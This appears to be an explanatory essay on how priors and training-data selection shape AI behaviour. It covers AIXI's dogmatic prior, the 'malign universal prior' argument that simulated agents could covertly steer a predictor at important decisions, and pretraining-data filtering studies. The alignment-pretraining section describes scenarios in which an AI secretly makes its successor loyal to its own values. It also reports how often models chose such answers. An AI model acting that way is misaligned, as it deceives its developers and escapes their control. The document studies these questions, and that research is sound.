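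*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) shows that real data differ from random data. Trained networks were used to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from several fields, and the labels of most datasets took far less space than random labels would need. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained language models with random weights had some of this bias. In another experiment, networks designed for photographs learned from tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, which had been rearranged into images. Mathematical guarantees accounted for most of the networks' performance.

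On this evidence, a bias towards compressible data is an assumption about what the world is like. People can make that assumption without wanting the world to be simple, and it could be wrong. It doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because all the evidence for it comes from data people have already seen. It also leaves open how to measure simplicity, since a program that produces the same data may be short in one programming language and long in another.

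### The universal prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that explicitly favors simpler hypotheses. It uses a *universal prior*, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including programs that simulate worlds with agents in them, and more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has *K* bits, its weight is about 2^−*K*, so a 10-bit hypothesis gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Program lengths depend on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language.

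For prediction, this dependence has a limited cost. Let *w* be the prior weight of the best hypothesis. The universal predictor averages all hypotheses by weight, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations is at least *w* times the probability that the best hypothesis gives. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a bound on logarithmic loss:

total loss of the universal predictor ≤ total loss of the best hypothesis + log₂(1/*w*)

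If the best hypothesis takes 100 bits to write, the universal predictor loses at most about 100 bits more than that hypothesis does, however long the sequence. If we switch to another machine, and a 50-bit program can translate the old language into the new one, the bound rises to about 150 bits. Over a million predictions, that is 0.00015 bits each. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a similar result, that changing the machine adds only a bounded number of wrong predictions when the sequence follows a computable rule.

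The bound limits the number of extra errors but not how much harm each one does. It can also be very large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any given sequence, the difference in complexity between two machines can be arbitrarily large. If the translator takes a billion bits, the guarantee doesn't help anyone who needs a good forecast this year.

### AIXI and the indifference prior

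AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that combines a universal prior with the pursuit of reward. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. Some of these programs stop returning anything, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. No computer can run it, but researchers have used it as a standard for what an ideal agent would do. Below, the value of a policy is its expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

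A predictor observes what happened whatever it predicted, but an agent observes only what follows from the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct reference machines on which AIXI fails, which shows that AIXI has no guarantee like the one for prediction.

One of these machines produces the *indifference prior*. Suppose AIXI cares only about the next *m* steps and has two actions, left and right. On the altered machine, every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the environment treats left as right and right as left at that step. All settings of these bits are equally long and therefore equally likely. So for every program that rewards going left at step 3, an equally likely program gives the same reward for going right.

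Every action then has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own switch and earlier steps reveal nothing about its setting. The result resembles the no-free-lunch theorem in that a prior that treats all actions alike gives the agent no reason to choose one over another.

### The dogmatic prior

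The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow a policy that somebody else has chosen. Let π be any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "always do nothing", and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, meaning the weighted average of all environments. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it zero reward, and continues to do so forever. They call this going to hell. The new mixture is

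ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Because ξ is still part of it, every computable environment keeps some weight, and the prior still counts as universal. Rescaled to total 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out about 99.01% sure of ν and 0.99% sure of ξ. If it deviates from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. A deviation is therefore worth at most

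0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

If the agent obeys, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the value of obeying is π's expected value under ξ. As long as that value is more than 0.01, obeying is the only optimal action. For example, if π is to do nothing and its value is 0.02, the agent does nothing, even if some other policy would in fact earn the maximum of 1.

While the agent obeys, nothing it observes weakens its belief in ν, under which disobedience earns no reward. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens while it obeys, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of ν and are still 100 to 1 after a million obedient steps. A single disobedient step that earned any reward would refute ν, but the agent has no reason to take one.

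A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem. When it is nearly certain that π's next guess is wrong, it expects almost nothing from obeying π, so it has almost nothing to lose by disobeying. An agent with a longer horizon still obeys, because it expects disobedience to forfeit later rewards.

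If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. A designer could therefore produce any behaviour by changing the prior and leaving the rewards alone. Leike and Hutter say that the problem affects Bayesian agents generally if designers can reweight the prior as they like. They note an exception for agents whose horizon keeps growing, in a class of environments where the agent can always get back to where it was and so can't be permanently trapped in a bad state.

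### What happens to the measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score is the value of the agent's policy in each computable environment, weighted by a universal prior and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ *w*(ν) *V*(π, ν)

Here ν stands for any environment, *w*(ν) is its weight, and *V*(π, ν) is the value of policy π in it. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when the score uses an ordinary reference machine.

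One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the test's weights so that it scores badly. Suppose 99% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

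Comparing policies across environments without weighting the environments doesn't produce a ranking. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, because for any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. Somebody has to decide which environments matter more before one agent can be called more intelligent than another.

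### Whether bad priors matter in practice

Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Markus Müller tried to identify one by how easily machines can simulate one another, and proved that this method gives no answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from some ordinary machine. This rule excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its translator can take as many bits as the agent has steps to live.

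The test is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of π, but "always do nothing" is a short one. The test also requires an ordinary machine to start from, so someone still has to choose one. Nobody is likely to pick a strongly dogmatic prior by accident, but an agent can get stuck without one, because any prior that makes an untried action look bad enough will keep the agent from trying it.

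A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, and its average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. However, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where its actions no longer make any difference, so that any action is as good as the best one.

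Another method is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, it would act as if the threat were false in about one draw in 101, and could then discover that disobeying earns more reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value of this method converges to that of the best policy, and that the total reward lost to learning grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it can't, someone has to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for the information.

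Defenders of universal priors can also say that the differences between these priors disappear with enough data. This is largely true for prediction. But AIXI's value estimates converge only for the policy it follows, so it may never learn what other actions are worth.

No computer can calculate a universal prior, and the usual defence is that computers can approximate it. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this defence is in tension with the appeal to convergence, even for prediction, because computable approximations don't always converge. Relying on convergence requires the real, uncomputable prior, so anyone who uses an approximation loses the assurance that the choice of machine will stop mattering.

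The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that a program can generate. To construct the sequence, we run the predictor at each step and choose whichever next bit it gives the lower probability. The predictor therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the universal prior for *some* choice of machine and computing limits. Describing a system as such an approximation therefore tells us very little about what it assumes, and doesn't show that its assumptions are neutral. A particular predictor may still work well on the data it receives, but we have to test it to find out.

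### When a prior works as a preference

An agent has an *implicit preference* when its design makes it tend to favour some outcomes, although nobody wrote this down as a goal. The dogmatic agent has an implicit preference for inaction. Its rewards have nothing to do with inaction, but it gives up almost everything to remain inactive, and an observer who saw only its behaviour would think inaction was its goal.

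This differs from an ordinary goal when somebody else supplies the missing evidence. If an engineer forces the agent to act once and it receives some reward, which was impossible under ν, the probability of ν drops to zero and the agent begins to look for more reward. An agent that valued inaction for its own sake would go back to doing nothing. A prior works as a preference when the agent's choices determine what it observes and the prior makes the informative choices look too bad to try.

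A predictor that learns from a fixed archive isn't in this position. Nor is a weather model, which gets the next day's weather as data no matter what it forecast. Its prior is only a belief, and data can correct it. How long the correction takes may matter a great deal. For example, two learners might estimate how often a drug harms a certain group of patients. One starts as if it had already seen 1 harmed patient in 10, and the other as if it had seen 1 in 1,000. Then 2 of the first 10 real patients are harmed. The estimates are now 3/20, or 15%, and 3/1,010, or about 0.3%. If the rate stays at 20% for 100,000 patients, both estimates end up within about 0.2 percentage points of it. Neither learner preferred that patients be harmed, but a doctor who relied on the second one early on would have kept prescribing the drug.

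A predictor can also become like the dogmatic agent because of how people use it. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, and its model starts with an estimate of 30% for applicants from one district. The bank turns them all down and never learns whether they would have repaid. Retraining the model on the bank's records leaves the estimate where it was, even if the true risk is 5%. The bank could find out by lending to a few of these applicants at random, but it would first have to decide how many bad loans it will risk to treat the district fairly.

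## Whether a simplicity prior can carry the preferences of other agents

The bank's model stays wrong because the bank acts on its forecasts. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior could go wrong even in a predictor that only observes. This prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and some of these simulate worlds containing agents who may want a forecast to come out a certain way. If those agents can influence the forecast, the prior is "malign", and a predictor with no goals would serve the goals of agents unknown to its designers.

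Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail, using another name for the universal prior. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole worlds.
2. Agents with preferences evolve in some of these worlds.
3. Some of these agents realise that their world contributes to the universal prior, and want to influence whoever uses that prior to make decisions.
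4. They can do so by making their world's output match the data the user has collected so far, and then departing from the truth at an important decision.
5. For some important decisions, programs like this are shorter than the honest program, which simulates the user's own world and reads off what the sensor records. They therefore have most of the weight in the forecast.

Xu uses an imaginary programming language, python^10, to show how the shortest way to predict a camera could go through somebody else's universe. In python^10, programmers have to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times, so the command "print" takes 50 letters. But the command "exec" runs any quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type the 40 letters of "exec" and put everything else in quotes. If python^10 had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, these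 programs would bypass them.

### The argument in bits

A world with simple laws takes few bits to specify. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, which enthusiasts have programmed in as little as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern, guessing that some pattern on an 8 × 8 board would eventually produce intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Life might take an unimaginably long time to evolve in this world, but the universal prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time.

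The agents also have to want to interfere. Picking out an outcome of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so if one civilisation in 1,000 would try, specifying one that would adds about 10 bits.

The agents then need a channel, a part of their world that they control and the program outputs. They also have to reproduce the user's data, which could run to gigabytes, but the program doesn't have to contain the data because the agents can find it by simulating other worlds and looking for people who are about to base an important decision on the universal prior. The program needs only enough bits to pick one prediction from the agents' list of targets, or about 50 bits if the list has a quadrillion entries. Xu argues that the agents can keep the list short by ignoring users whose reference machine makes the agents' world complicated, which might leave one world in a million or a billion,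 and by ignoring all but perhaps one decision in 1,000. Together these save 30 to 40 bits.

The honest program needs none of this, but it has to specify where in the world the data come from. Picking one planet out of a trillion trillion takes about 80 bits, and the program still has to find the camera and the moment to start. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| What the program has to specify | Honest (bits) | Manipulative (bits) |
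|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a world | 300 | 300 |
| Where and how to read the output | 200 | 40 |
| Agents who try to interfere | 0 | 10 |
| Which prediction they target | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

The manipulative program therefore has 2^100 times the weight of the honest one. Past data can't separate them, because both predicted all of it correctly. But if 80 bits were enough to locate the camera, the honest program would total 380 bits and have about a million times the weight of its rival. So the argument depends on whether describing the camera's location takes more bits than describing the manipulators' channel, motive and target combined. Xu's figures are guesses too, and could easily be off by 20 bits in either direction.

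### Objections to the premises

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for years and then lie without the lie adding to its length, because the agents decide to lie themselves and nobody has to write the lie into the program. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program sounds more complicated than one that keeps predicting correctly.

The loss bound for universal predictors limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. If the honest program takes 500 bits and never errs, the universal predictor's total loss is at most about 500 bits. A forecast that gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits of loss, so there can be only about 50 forecasts that bad in total, though 50 could be enough to do the damage. In a review under Xu's essay, John Wentworth concluded that enough data would eliminate the manipulators, except where the guarantee fails, such as when the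 future depends on the predictor's output. Christiano answered that the agents could choose to lie only about important decisions on which nobody gets feedback.

Other objections concern the agents' control over the output. The simplest thing for a program to read might be one cell of the Game of Life from the first moment onwards, long before anyone exists to control it. Xu, following Christiano, replies that the honest program has a similar problem, because reading a universe through one camera from one particular day isn't simple either. That is fair, but the agents also can't tell which part of their world the program is reading. If they guess wrong, the output won't match the user's data and the program will lose all its weight. The 40 bits in the table have to account for that guess.

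The uncomputability of the universal prior causes more trouble. The agents can influence this prior, but they can't work out how people use it, because they won't find anyone using it in the computable worlds they search. They may find people using a computable approximation, which they can study but can't influence. Anyone who needs an answer in a reasonable time has to cut off slow programs, and the agents' own world is extremely slow because it has to evolve life and then simulate other worlds.

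Defenders reply that the agents may not need to calculate the prior to influence it, just as an adviser can often guess what will win a government's trust without simulating the whole cabinet. They add that if some world did contain a device that calculated the prior, the agents could simulate that world up to the device's first use, because everything before then would be computable. These replies may save the argument for ideal predictors, but they don't show that a real machine would give weight to programs it can neither run nor reason about.

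Rival manipulators might also cancel out. If as many agents want a forecast raised as lowered, none can expect to gain much by interfering. Xu replies that the world with the shortest program may outweigh all the others. Even if 100 worlds were evenly matched, the agents in each could decide to take a 1% chance of interfering, which leaves a 37% chance that interference comes from exactly one world.

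### A predictor that doesn't know it is one

The universal prior does not reflect the fact that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. This could suggest that nothing in the prior favours worlds whose agents target machines like the predictor. Cole Wyeth was sceptical of Christiano's argument for related reasons, and explains why he now partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

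Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. Under the universal prior, the data might just as well come from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that they reach a machine that somebody uses. Adversaria's program can leave out most of these bits, because Adversaria would simulate only decision-makers. Wyeth at first overlooked this advantage, reasoning that Adversaria's program would also have to specify the right planet.

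This advantage is limited. Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life, so any program that contains those laws can define "intelligence" in a few more bits. The honest program could use that definition to locate the predictor, so it shouldn't be much longer than Adversaria's. Still, even 10 extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely under the prior.

Wyeth's remaining doubts are mostly about how many conditions must hold for Adversaria to succeed. It must have simple laws, evolve life fairly soon (since a very late moment may take many bits to specify) and have enormous computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about worlds they can never reach, and may have to coordinate with rivals they can't fully simulate. The predictor must be able to work out what they want. Every important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis, although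 the worry could last for many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

An obvious fix is to build a predictor whose hypotheses include its own place in the world. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which grew out of conversations with Christiano and others, explains why this might not be enough. Such a predictor would try to work out which physical machines have received the same data as it has. Aliens could build many of these machines, feed them the data and then follow it with any bits they chose. They could even put the machines on real planets run as zoos, so that nothing was simulated. Most machines with that history would then belong to the aliens, so the predictor would predict the bits the aliens chose.

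We could give more weight to machines whose decisions affect more of the universe, which would count against the zoos. But then somebody would have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything about it, and that value judgment would become part of the prior.

### The same argument without a universal prior

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humans ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president would approve, ten years later, of having fought some aliens or of having surrendered to them. The humans would almost certainly win a war. But the oracle reasons that other civilisations could easily simulate millions of oracles at moments like this one, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the simulators' values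 are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours, and that they would therefore show it a president who is content after surrendering but regretful after going to war.

Suppose the oracle is 99% sure that it is in such a simulation. In the real world, the president would approve of war with a probability of 90% and of surrender with a probability of 10%. The oracle's forecasts are then:

- approval after war: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%
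- approval after surrender: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 99.1%

The humans surrender, although the oracle has answered their question honestly. One problem is that the oracle and the humans may have different evidence. If the simulators simulate only the oracle, a farmer who loses his home to the aliens has good reason to think he isn't in that simulation. But Matolcsi thinks the main problem is that the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. A real decision may affect a large part of the universe, while a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects very little. If the real decision matters a million times as much, war scores 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9,000 and surrender scores about 1,001, so the same probabilities now favour war.

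In an infinite universe, one can't simply count simulations. The universal prior weights them instead, so a single simulation in an easily specified place can have as much weight as millions of copies. Matolcsi says the two arguments are otherwise the same.

This version largely avoids the objection from uncomputability, because it needs only a predictor that gives significant weight to the possibility of a simulation and can guess what the simulators want. If the predictor couldn't guess this, it would assign approval in the simulations the same probability after war as after surrender. Its forecasts would then be 50.4% for war and 49.6% for surrender, and the humans would still choose correctly.

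### What would follow for practical predictors

A working weather model or language model doesn't search through every program. It has a fixed size and far too little computing time to evolve a civilisation and let it study other worlds. Matolcsi also doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

Penalising slow programs would help even in theory. A *speed prior* adds a penalty of about one bit each time the running time doubles. If the manipulative program in the table took 10^60 times as long to run as the honest one, its penalty would be about 200 bits larger, turning its 100-bit lead into a 100-bit deficit. But a program might reason about what simulators would do without simulating them, and *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that such reasoning can be both short and fast.

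Researchers disagree about how far the danger extends. In another review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Christiano thinks it is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because the agents inside the hypotheses would have to be far more capable than the predictor's users, a situation designers should avoid anyway. Christiano's view seems better supported for present systems, since nobody in this debate has shown such an agent arising in one. Kosoy's concern is about predictors capable enough to reason about simulators in detail.

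If the argument did hold for some future predictor, a long record of accurate forecasts wouldn't justify trusting it on a momentous question whose answer nobody could check. This would matter for the Scientist AI, whose planned prior also favours short descriptions. The argument wouldn't imply that simple hypotheses are usually false. The predictor's everyday forecasts could also still be sound, because manipulators keep their weight only by predicting well.

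## Data selection in self-supervised pretraining

A language model's predictions depend on its training text as well as on its loss function and prior. The text for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, can run to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody could read that much, so developers choose the text through a series of automatic steps. Each step changes how much influence different people's writing has over the model.

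### From the web to a training set

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google researchers turned the pages from April 2019 into a corpus called C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines what they kept and what they removed. Cleaning reduced the English pages from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, about 11% of the original.

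Crawling already favours some countries. About 51% of a sample of C4's pages came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page comes from, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server abroad, but nearly every Nigerian site would have to be hosted abroad to explain a gap that large.

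The next step is *language identification*. A classifier estimates the probability that each page is in the chosen language, and developers discard pages below a threshold. C4's threshold for English was 0.99, while other pipelines have used 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold formula implies that 0.99 suits somebody who thinks admitting one non-English page is as bad as losing 99 English ones.

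In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose websites such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, then ran ten common filters on another page from each site. Language filters could remove English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, partly because the filters treat each page as being in only one language. Pages that listed products also got low scores, since a list of names and sizes contains little ordinary English. Similar losses occur within other languages. For example, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web text, covers standard Somali but not Maay Maay, which many people in southern Somalia speak.

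*Quality filtering* is supposed to separate good writing from spam and boilerplate. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The more a page resembled the favoured sources, the more likely it was to enter the training data. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large, urban, or in an area with expensive houses and many graduates.

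Each of these effects was modest. The regression implies that a school in an entirely urban county scores 6.9 percentage points higher than a similar school in an entirely rural one. Having 60% of local adults with degrees instead of 15% adds about 2.7 points, and houses worth four times as much add another 2. Together these differences come to nearly 12 points, but all the factors in the regression explain only about 14% of the variation between schools.

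The filter mostly measured resemblance to the texts that OpenAI had picked as examples. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with other standards of quality. News sites with a poor record for accuracy scored as well as reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the score depended far more on the question than on the examiners' marks, and essays about advertising scored highest. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction. These results weaken the defence that schools with more money scored higher because they publish better articles.

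Even simple rules can remove far more pages from some kinds of website than from others. DeepMind's rules for its model Gopher check features such as length, repetition and symbols. Lucy and colleagues found that these rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers but 16% of those by counsellors. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. The high rates for fashion and jewellery don't require anyone at DeepMind to have had a view about either subject, because these sites probably rely on pictures, and the text that remains without them is short and repetitive.

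Some newer filters learn from a language model's ratings instead of from Wikipedia. The FineWeb-Edu filter, for example, learned from Llama 3's ratings of the educational value of web pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested this filter and 15 others on African American Language, and reported that this variety is more common in C4 before filtering. *SomaliWeb v1* still uses Wikipedia as its standard. Its filter checks how many five-character sequences a page shares with Somali Wikipedia, so it gives lower scores to news stories full of Somali names. A native speaker approved all 20 documents in a sample from the finished corpus, but checking the finished corpus can't reveal good text that the filter removed.

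A *blocklist* removes every page that contains a forbidden word. C4's list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. According to Dodge and colleagues, only 31% of the pages it removed were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. So were long documents, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus whose developers identified adult sites with a list that schools normally use to control internet access.

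The blocklist isn't the main reason C4 contains so little African American English, though. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the lost 42% would raise its share only to about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from other filters, from who publishes web pages, or from the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets and may miss the dialect in longer, more formal writing.

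*Deduplication* removes repeated text. If 50 websites carry the same news-agency story and developers keep one copy, the story loses 98% of its weight, and original local reporting gains relative weight. The 50 copies could be evidence that the story matters, or only that copying is easy. Lucy and colleagues left this step out of their audit, so we know less about which groups it helps or harms.

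Developers then set *mixture weights*, which determine how much each source contributes. Suppose a source makes up 10% of a corpus and developers triple it by showing the model every document in it three times. For every 100 tokens of the original corpus, the source now contributes 30 and everything else still contributes 90. Its new share is

30 / (30 + 90) = 25%

The share of everything else falls from 90% to 75%, so every other source loses a sixth of its influence although no text was removed. Repetition works like a heavier weight in the loss, as it did with the duplicated patients. GPT-3's mixture was about 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia.

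The mixture of sources in the training data can affect which associations a model learns. Dodge and colleagues counted emotionally charged words near the names of ethnic groups in C4. They found that 73.2% of those near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% of those near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model trained on C4 showed a matching bias when it had to pick which of two people was, for example, a bad driver. This is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, since they didn't train another model on a different mixture.

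Pretraining often ends with a shorter stage called *midtraining* or annealing, for which developers choose the text more carefully and often add exam-style questions. They frequently judge these choices by benchmark scores. DCLM, the web corpus behind several of the experiments below, was tuned heavily on tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, so there was less reason to include text that didn't help with any of these tests.

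### Text about how AI behaves

The web also contains much writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from novels to safety research. A model that has learned to continue such writing may, when given a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant", predict that the assistant will behave the same way. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same web text, varying only the material about AI.

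They compared four main versions:

- an ordinary model, trained on 550 billion tokens with no special treatment of AI;
- a filtered model, from whose data a keyword filter had removed most mentions of AI;
- a model whose data included about 1% of extra documents in which AIs act badly;
- a model whose data included about 1% of extra documents in which AIs act well.

The filter flagged about 9% of the documents, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of the others. Language models wrote the extra documents as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories.

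The main test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, which included swapping the order of the answers, and recorded how often the model chose the misaligned one.

The ordinary model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with bad examples 51% and the model with good examples 9%. These figures are for the 2,671 questions that the extra documents described scenarios from. On 1,503 textbook questions with no matching documents, the good examples reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference.

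The selection of text about AI is clearly value-laden by the test of changing one choice and holding the rest fixed. Yet nothing in this training rewarded a model for its effects on the world, and the models' choices depended on a prompt that cast them as an AI, so porby could still call them goal agnostic. Leaving the web's discussion of AI as it is gives 45% and removing most of it gives 31%, and no version is an obvious neutral baseline.

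It is less clear how much the models learned beyond this kind of dilemma. On a standard personality questionnaire, the extra documents barely changed traits such as extraversion and openness. In another experiment, fiction about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that the close match between their documents and their questions may explain much of the effect. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to read motives into such choices. The researchers trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs.

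### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

Filtering can also make a model safer by removing dangerous information from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to prevent people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to make biological weapons. They built a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, a little over 8% of the main pretraining data. A milder version used a classifier to keep nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage of training.

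On a test where the models had to assess each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens from relevant papers to try to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections that developers add after pretraining.

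But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Adding false biology to the training data failed to strengthen the protection and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers think the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

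A vaccine researcher needs some of the same facts as an attacker, so whoever decides how much to filter must judge how much help to give up to prevent harm. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. They point out that a company that keeps control of its model could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing facts.

Filtering works less well on tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text rated safe. They trained others of the same size on that text plus harmful text rewritten to explain the danger or show someone refusing to help, which they added from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least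 safe at the end of pretraining, and those given the rewritten text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Precise technical facts appear in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. But a model can behave badly without precise knowledge, and it may have to learn what bad behaviour looks like before it can avoid it. The results of Tice and colleagues fit this idea. Good examples helped much more than filtering did, and the examples often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. This is still a conjecture, and the evidence for it is not fully independent, because the ordinary model in *Alignment Pretraining* began as the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

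### What survives later training

In *post-training*, developers use example conversations and comparisons between answers to make a chatbot helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 260,000 comparisons. They also trained versions that saw the extra documents only in midtraining, or only in a short stage added at the end. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the questions with matching documents. The figures after post-training are for prompts that didn't tell the model it was an AI assistant.

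| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad examples at the very end only | 74% | 46% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good examples at the very end only | 1% | 15% |

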